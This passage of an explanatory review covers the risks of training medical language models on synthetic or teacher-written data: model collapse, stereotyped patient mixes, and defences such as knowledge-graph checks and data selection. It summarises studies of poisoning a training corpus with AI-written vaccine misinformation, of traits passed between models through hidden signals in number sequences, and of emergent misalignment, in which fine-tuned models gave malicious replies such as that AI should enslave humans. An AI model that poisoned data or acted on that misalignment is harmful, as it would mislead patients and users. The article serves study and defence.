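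More worryingly, the share of reports with "no acute findings" despite serious disease rose from 13.3 to 40.3 percent. The models received real X-rays throughout, but this didn't prevent training on poor reports from making their output worse.

He and colleagues also describe the models as increasingly confident, meaning that the models gave high probabilities to their own wording. In one experiment, the last model's perplexity was 1.08 on its own reports and 211.5 on real ones, so a developer who tested it only on synthetic text would think it was nearly perfect.

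### More synthetic text, or some real text

To look for a remedy, He and colleagues repeated the radiology experiment with GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and different training mixes. Each generation had 5,000 reports unless the table gives a different number. The first row is calculated from the reported increases.

| Training data after the first generation | Final perplexity on real reports |
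|---|---|
| None (first model, trained on real reports) | about 5.4 |
| All synthetic | 211.5 |
| All synthetic, growing to 25,000 reports | 346.6 |
| 25% real | 8.19 |
| 25% real, with quality filtering | 8.09 |
| 50% real | 6.81 |
| 75% real | 6.21 |

He and colleagues conclude that adding synthetic reports made the damage worse. But the figure of 211.5 has a standard deviation of 209, so the difference between the two all-synthetic runs could be due to chance. The extra reports clearly didn't solve the problem. The example above would predict this, because drawing more samples can't recover a finding that the generator no longer produces.

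Real reports made a large difference even at 25 percent. The quality filter kept the three-quarters of synthetic reports most similar to real ones. It gave priority to the least typical half of the real reports, because those are more likely to describe unusual patients. This is a sensible design, since favouring typical records among the real reports too would remove the cases that synthetic data tend to lose.

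The filter helped only slightly, however. With 25 percent real reports in the mix, it raised the final vocabulary from 43 to 93 words, compared with several thousand for the first model. The all-synthetic run ended with 62 words, so adding real reports without the filter didn't preserve vocabulary by this measure. Most of the improvement in perplexity came from the real reports, which He and colleagues suggest may need to make up at least 50 to 75 percent of the training data.

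### How far this applies to a teacher-written dataset

For UltraMedical and MeditronFO, a large teacher model wrote the answers once and a different model was trained on them, so neither was built in a loop like this. The closest match in the experiments by He and colleagues is the first round of training on synthetic text.

In the same study, two physicians edited 100 discharge summaries, covering 25 patients and four generations of model, until each was clinically acceptable. They changed 56.8 percent of the text from a model trained on real summaries and 65.4 percent from a model trained on that model's output. With only 25 patients, the 95 percent interval for the first figure is 46.9 to 66.7 percent, which includes the second figure, so one round of training on model output may have done little harm. For the next two generations, the physicians changed an average of 87.6 percent of the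 text.

MeditronFO's teacher, gpt-oss-120b, was also given more text to work from than GPT-2. It saw five existing questions or a whole guideline before writing new questions, whereas GPT-2 had to write each radiology report from a single opening word. If 1 percent of the questions in the pool concern a particular disease, about 5 percent of the five-question prompts will include at least one of them, or about 10,500 prompts across the 215,000 exam-style drafts. The five questions are always drawn from the original pool rather than the last model's output, so a rare disease has many chances to reappear.

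Filtering can still narrow the data in one-step pipelines. MeditronFO's rejection sampling dropped about 8 percent of its multiple-choice questions. If a rare disease made up 1 percent of the questions, and the filter dropped 30 percent of those and 8 percent of the rest, the disease's share would fall to 0.76 percent in one pass. Developers can check for this by comparing how often each diagnosis appears before and after filtering. They can then restore the missing cases from real sources or ask a clinician to answer the dropped questions.

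The risk would grow if developers trained each new teacher model on the previous student model's answers. This could happen if they repeated the fully open self-distillation that Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues suggest for future work. Keeping human-written questions in the training data would protect the range of topics but not necessarily the range of advice, because a model would still write every answer.

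### Patients who fit the stereotype

A generator can cover every disease and still assign diseases to the wrong mix of patients. Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *The Lancet Digital Health*, asked GPT-4 to write clinical vignettes and found that it assigned conditions to patients in stereotyped ways. Its lists of possible diagnoses also tended to follow stereotypes of race and sex. GPT-4 wrote many of the questions in UltraMedical and the tasks in MedInstruct-52k, so the finding is relevant to both datasets.

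Some diseases are more common in one group, and a dataset should show that, but exaggerating the difference causes harm. Suppose a disease causes 10 percent of cases of a certain symptom, 60 percent of people with the disease are women, and the other causes affect men and women equally. The table shows the chance that a patient with the symptom has the disease, first in reality and then in a synthetic dataset where 95 percent of patients with the disease are women.

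| Patient | Reality | Synthetic dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 11.8% | 17.4% |
| Man | 8.2% | 1.1% |

A model that learned these frequencies would give the disease a very low probability in men. An exam might not reveal this, because exam questions also often describe a typical patient.

In the X-ray image experiment, He and colleagues found that the share of images appearing to show men rose from 53.2 to 69.5 percent over four generations, and ages clustered around 60. They measured this shift in the images, not in the clinical notes. Synthetic X-rays have no real patients whose age and sex could be checked, so the figures are based on estimates from images whose quality was falling.

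Growing the synthetic set fivefold didn't stop the drift, and the male share reached 74.2 percent. Using 50 percent real images brought the male share back to 52.6 percent, but the results for sex didn't improve steadily with the share of real data. Age improved more slowly. The average gap from the real age distribution fell only from 10.3 years with no real images to 7.6 years with 75 percent real images.

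A teacher model can also pass traits to a student through text that seems unrelated to them. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure computer code, which made it misbehave on other subjects. They then had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on these sequences also misbehaved, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations. The effect depended on the teacher and student having the same or closely matched base models, so it is a greater concern for self-distillation than for MeditronFO, where OpenAI's model taught models from other developers.

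Neither experiment tested whether a student model trained on stereotyped medical cases is less accurate for the patients those cases leave out. Newer teacher models also may not produce the same stereotypes as GPT-4. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same diseases, one with patients chosen by the teacher and one with patients whose ages and sexes are drawn from population statistics. Clinicians could then compare the copies' answers to cases that differ only in the patient's age or sex.

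Without waiting for that result, developers can use statistics to choose each patient's age, sex and background and put these details in the generation prompt, so the patient mix for a disease no longer depends on the teacher model. MeditronFO's clinicians improved the prompts' wording for settings outside the United States, but better wording alone doesn't guarantee a realistic mix of patients.

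### Deliberate medical misinformation

In data poisoning, someone deliberately puts false material into a training set. To test this for medicine, Alber and colleagues (2025) added AI-written medical misinformation to the Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. Their study appeared in *Nature Medicine*, and NYU Langone, the health system where they work, has summarised it.

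Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001 percent) with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content in the model's output by 4.8 percent. This took about 2,000 false articles. The researchers had produced 150,000 in 24 hours, so writing them wasn't a serious obstacle.

The 2,000 false articles made up only 0.001 percent of the Pile, but they were concentrated on vaccines. Vaccines fill only a small part of the Pile, so the false articles must have made up a much larger share of the text on that subject. In MeditronFO, 0.001 percent of the 533,888 records would be about five records. Five false answers on different subjects would probably do less harm than 2,000 articles repeating similar claims, so 0.001 percent isn't a general safety limit for fine-tuning data.

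The standard medical benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026) concludes that benchmark scores can't serve as the main sign of safety and recommends several layers of checks. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (2026) describes having experts screen all the data as impractical and prohibitively expensive. Harmful data can also pass automatic screening.

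Alber and colleagues proposed checking a model's output against a knowledge graph, which is a database of established relationships between medical concepts, such as which drug treats which disease. In a simulation, this check caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content from poisoned models. It works with any model and runs on ordinary computers, so dataset developers could also apply it to a teacher model's answers before training on them.

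The result covers only how much harmful content the check catches. Developers would also need to know how often it flags correct advice, which was the main weakness of the web-search check that Farrow and colleagues tested. A knowledge graph is also limited to the relationships it stores, so one that links warfarin to blood clots but contains no doses would not catch a tenfold overdose.

### Bad medical advice and wider misbehaviour

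Poisoning usually makes a model repeat particular false claims. Fine-tuning a model on harmful answers in one narrow subject can also change how it behaves in others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful or malicious replies, including some saying that AI should enslave humans, to 20 percent of a set of unrelated questions, compared with none before the training.

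Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the apparent intention behind an answer matters as well as its content, since an unrequested security hole looks like an attempt to harm the user.

Training on bad medical advice can have the same effect. Betley and colleagues describe later work in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations produced misbehaviour rates of up to 40 percent. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), a model trained on bad medical advice misbehaved in 360 of 1,344 replies (26.8 percent) to prompts on other subjects.

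Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used GPT-4o to write 6,000 health questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The obviously wrong answers included telling a person never to see a doctor. Training GPT-4o on either set of wrong answers made it misbehave broadly, but training it on the correct answers did not. Across the subjects tested, the subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than the obviously wrong ones.

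The researchers then examined the model with a sparse autoencoder, which separates internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. One feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. Their explanation is that training on harmful advice strengthens this character because it is more likely to give such advice, and its other habits then appear on other subjects.

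Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. When a judge model rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for inaccurate advice, o3-mini began to misbehave more widely. So scores alone can cause the problem, even if the training data contain no harmful answers to copy. This judge was deliberately set up to prefer errors, unlike the ordinary judges whose scores medical models exploit.

### Whether ordinary teacher errors do the same

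Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues cite Betley and colleagues for the claim that even small amounts of incorrect information can cause disproportionate misalignment. The claim goes beyond Betley and colleagues' experiment, because every answer in the insecure-code dataset was harmful. A medical teacher model such as gpt-oss-120b is meant to answer correctly and sometimes fails.

Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 records and varied the share of wrong answers. Mild misbehaviour appeared when 75 percent of the code answers were insecure or when 25 percent of the health answers were subtly wrong. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active at only 5 percent wrong answers, when ordinary tests still detected no misbehaviour.

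In MeditronFO's early audit, the clinician found factual errors in six of 60 records (10 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 5 to 20 percent). That interval is entirely below the 25 percent at which Wang and colleagues saw misbehaviour, but mostly above the 5 percent at which the internal feature changed. The comparison is rough because an audited record could be mostly correct with one mistake, whereas GPT-4o wrote the false health answers to be wrong.

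A simple calculation suggests why that matters. Suppose a careful adviser is wrong 2 percent of the time and a malicious one 90 percent. Each wrong answer makes the malicious adviser 45 times more likely relative to the careful one, and each right answer makes it 9.8 times less likely. If all the answers are wrong, the evidence for malice is soon overwhelming. If one in ten is wrong, the nine right answers far outweigh it, and the evidence favours the careful adviser. In this example, the evidence favours malice once more than about 37 percent of the answers are wrong. Real training doesn't match the calculation exactly, since misbehaviour began at 25 percent in the health experiment.

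The other data mixed with bad medical advice can also affect whether a model misbehaves on other subjects. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, on half bad medical advice and half ordinary chat, and neither showed significant misbehaviour on other subjects. GPT-4o began to misbehave when correct health answers made up three-quarters of its training mix, so a larger share of good data doesn't always give more protection. The two experiments used different models and different bad advice, and there is probably no single safe percentage.

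Removing some of the harmful records may not help much either. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained models on bad advice about careers, cars and education. The model trained on career advice misbehaved in about 45 percent of replies. They estimated how much each record contributed to the misbehavior and retrained without the most influential fifth, which lowered the rate to about 40 percent. Removing a random fifth barely changed the rate. All the records were harmful, so even the least influential ones produced a misaligned model.

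A small amount of good data can reverse the effect. Wang and colleagues took a model that misbehaved after training on insecure code and trained it for 35 steps on correct health advice. Misbehaviour fell to 0.5 percent of replies. In a broader test, some other kinds of misbehaviour did not return to their original level.

Ordinary teacher errors therefore seem unlikely to make a medical model malicious, especially if they are scattered through mostly correct answers, but they can still make it wrong about medicine. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines emergent misalignment to exclude this, because a model trained on bad medical advice that only gives more bad medical advice has learned its task. Such advice is the more direct danger to patients, and a model could pass every test for broad misbehaviour and still recommend ten times the correct dose.

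If a teacher model makes the same error every time, the effect on the student may be closer to that of poisoning than of carelessness. The student would be trained on one false claim in many records, as in the vaccine experiment, and whether anyone intended the error would make no difference to the training. The main difference is that an attacker can choose the most harmful claim and write thousands of versions of it, while a teacher's error appears only where its questions happen to involve it.

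*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) describes earlier evidence that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the data aren't overtly malicious. Betley and colleagues found that this is separate from the broadly malicious behavior they saw in models trained on insecure code. Those models usually still refused harmful requests, while models trained to stop refusing complied with them but did not show the same broadly malicious behavior.

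Domingues and colleagues offer a way to separate these effects. Their benchmark compares a model before and after fine-tuning on eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content, and leaves out questions on the fine-tuning subject. It also measures refusals and general ability, since a model that has become less capable can look misaligned. Most of the harmful datasets have a control dataset with the same questions and good answers, and models trained on the controls showed almost no misbehaviour.

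The experiments on broad misbehaviour used answers that were harmful by design, so they can't show what a teacher model's natural mistakes would do. Developers could find out by training one copy of a model on several thousand records containing those mistakes and another on the same records after clinicians had corrected them, then testing both copies on medical and non-medical questions.

### Real answers need checking too

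The real data that helped in the experiments by He and colleagues were professional hospital records. Answers from a consultation website may be less reliable. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol score the safety of all 100,000 exchanges in HealthCareMagic-100k, the collection of doctors' replies used to train ChatDoctor. Only 27.68 percent received one of the two safest scores on a five-point scale.

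The other 72 percent weren't necessarily medically wrong. The scale was designed for AI answers to patients, and its categories include practising medicine without a licence, so a doctor who named a likely diagnosis and a prescription might lose points for something doctors are allowed to do. But a model that copied the reply would be diagnosing without a licence and without examining the patient, so the low score is still a useful warning.

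Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite 45,000 of the replies to be safer without refusing to help. Clinicians reviewed 25,000 of these rewrites, which became the trusted set. The other 20,000 went into a candidate pool with 5,000 original replies scored as high-risk. A selection method then learned a weight for each candidate while training a model on both the candidates and the trusted set. It gave less weight to candidates that this model predicted poorly, on the assumption that unsafe replies would differ from the trusted ones.

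The final training data combined the trusted set, the highest-weighted candidates and 50,000 unscreened exchanges. On a test of patient safety, models trained on this data gave safe answers more often than models trained using the best competing selection method, by 4.64 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.00 for Qwen3-8B. A judge model scored the test, and its verdicts agreed well with clinicians' on a sample (kappa 0.73). Giving the safety data more weight in training made the models safer but somewhat reduced their medical ability.

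This kind of selection could also bring back the narrowing that real data are meant to prevent. A correct reply about a rare disease may be hard to predict because the model was trained on few like it, and the method would then give it less weight. Shi and colleagues added a term that keeps the weights from concentrating on a few examples, which should limit the problem. Developers could go further by ranking replies within each disease instead of across the whole pool.
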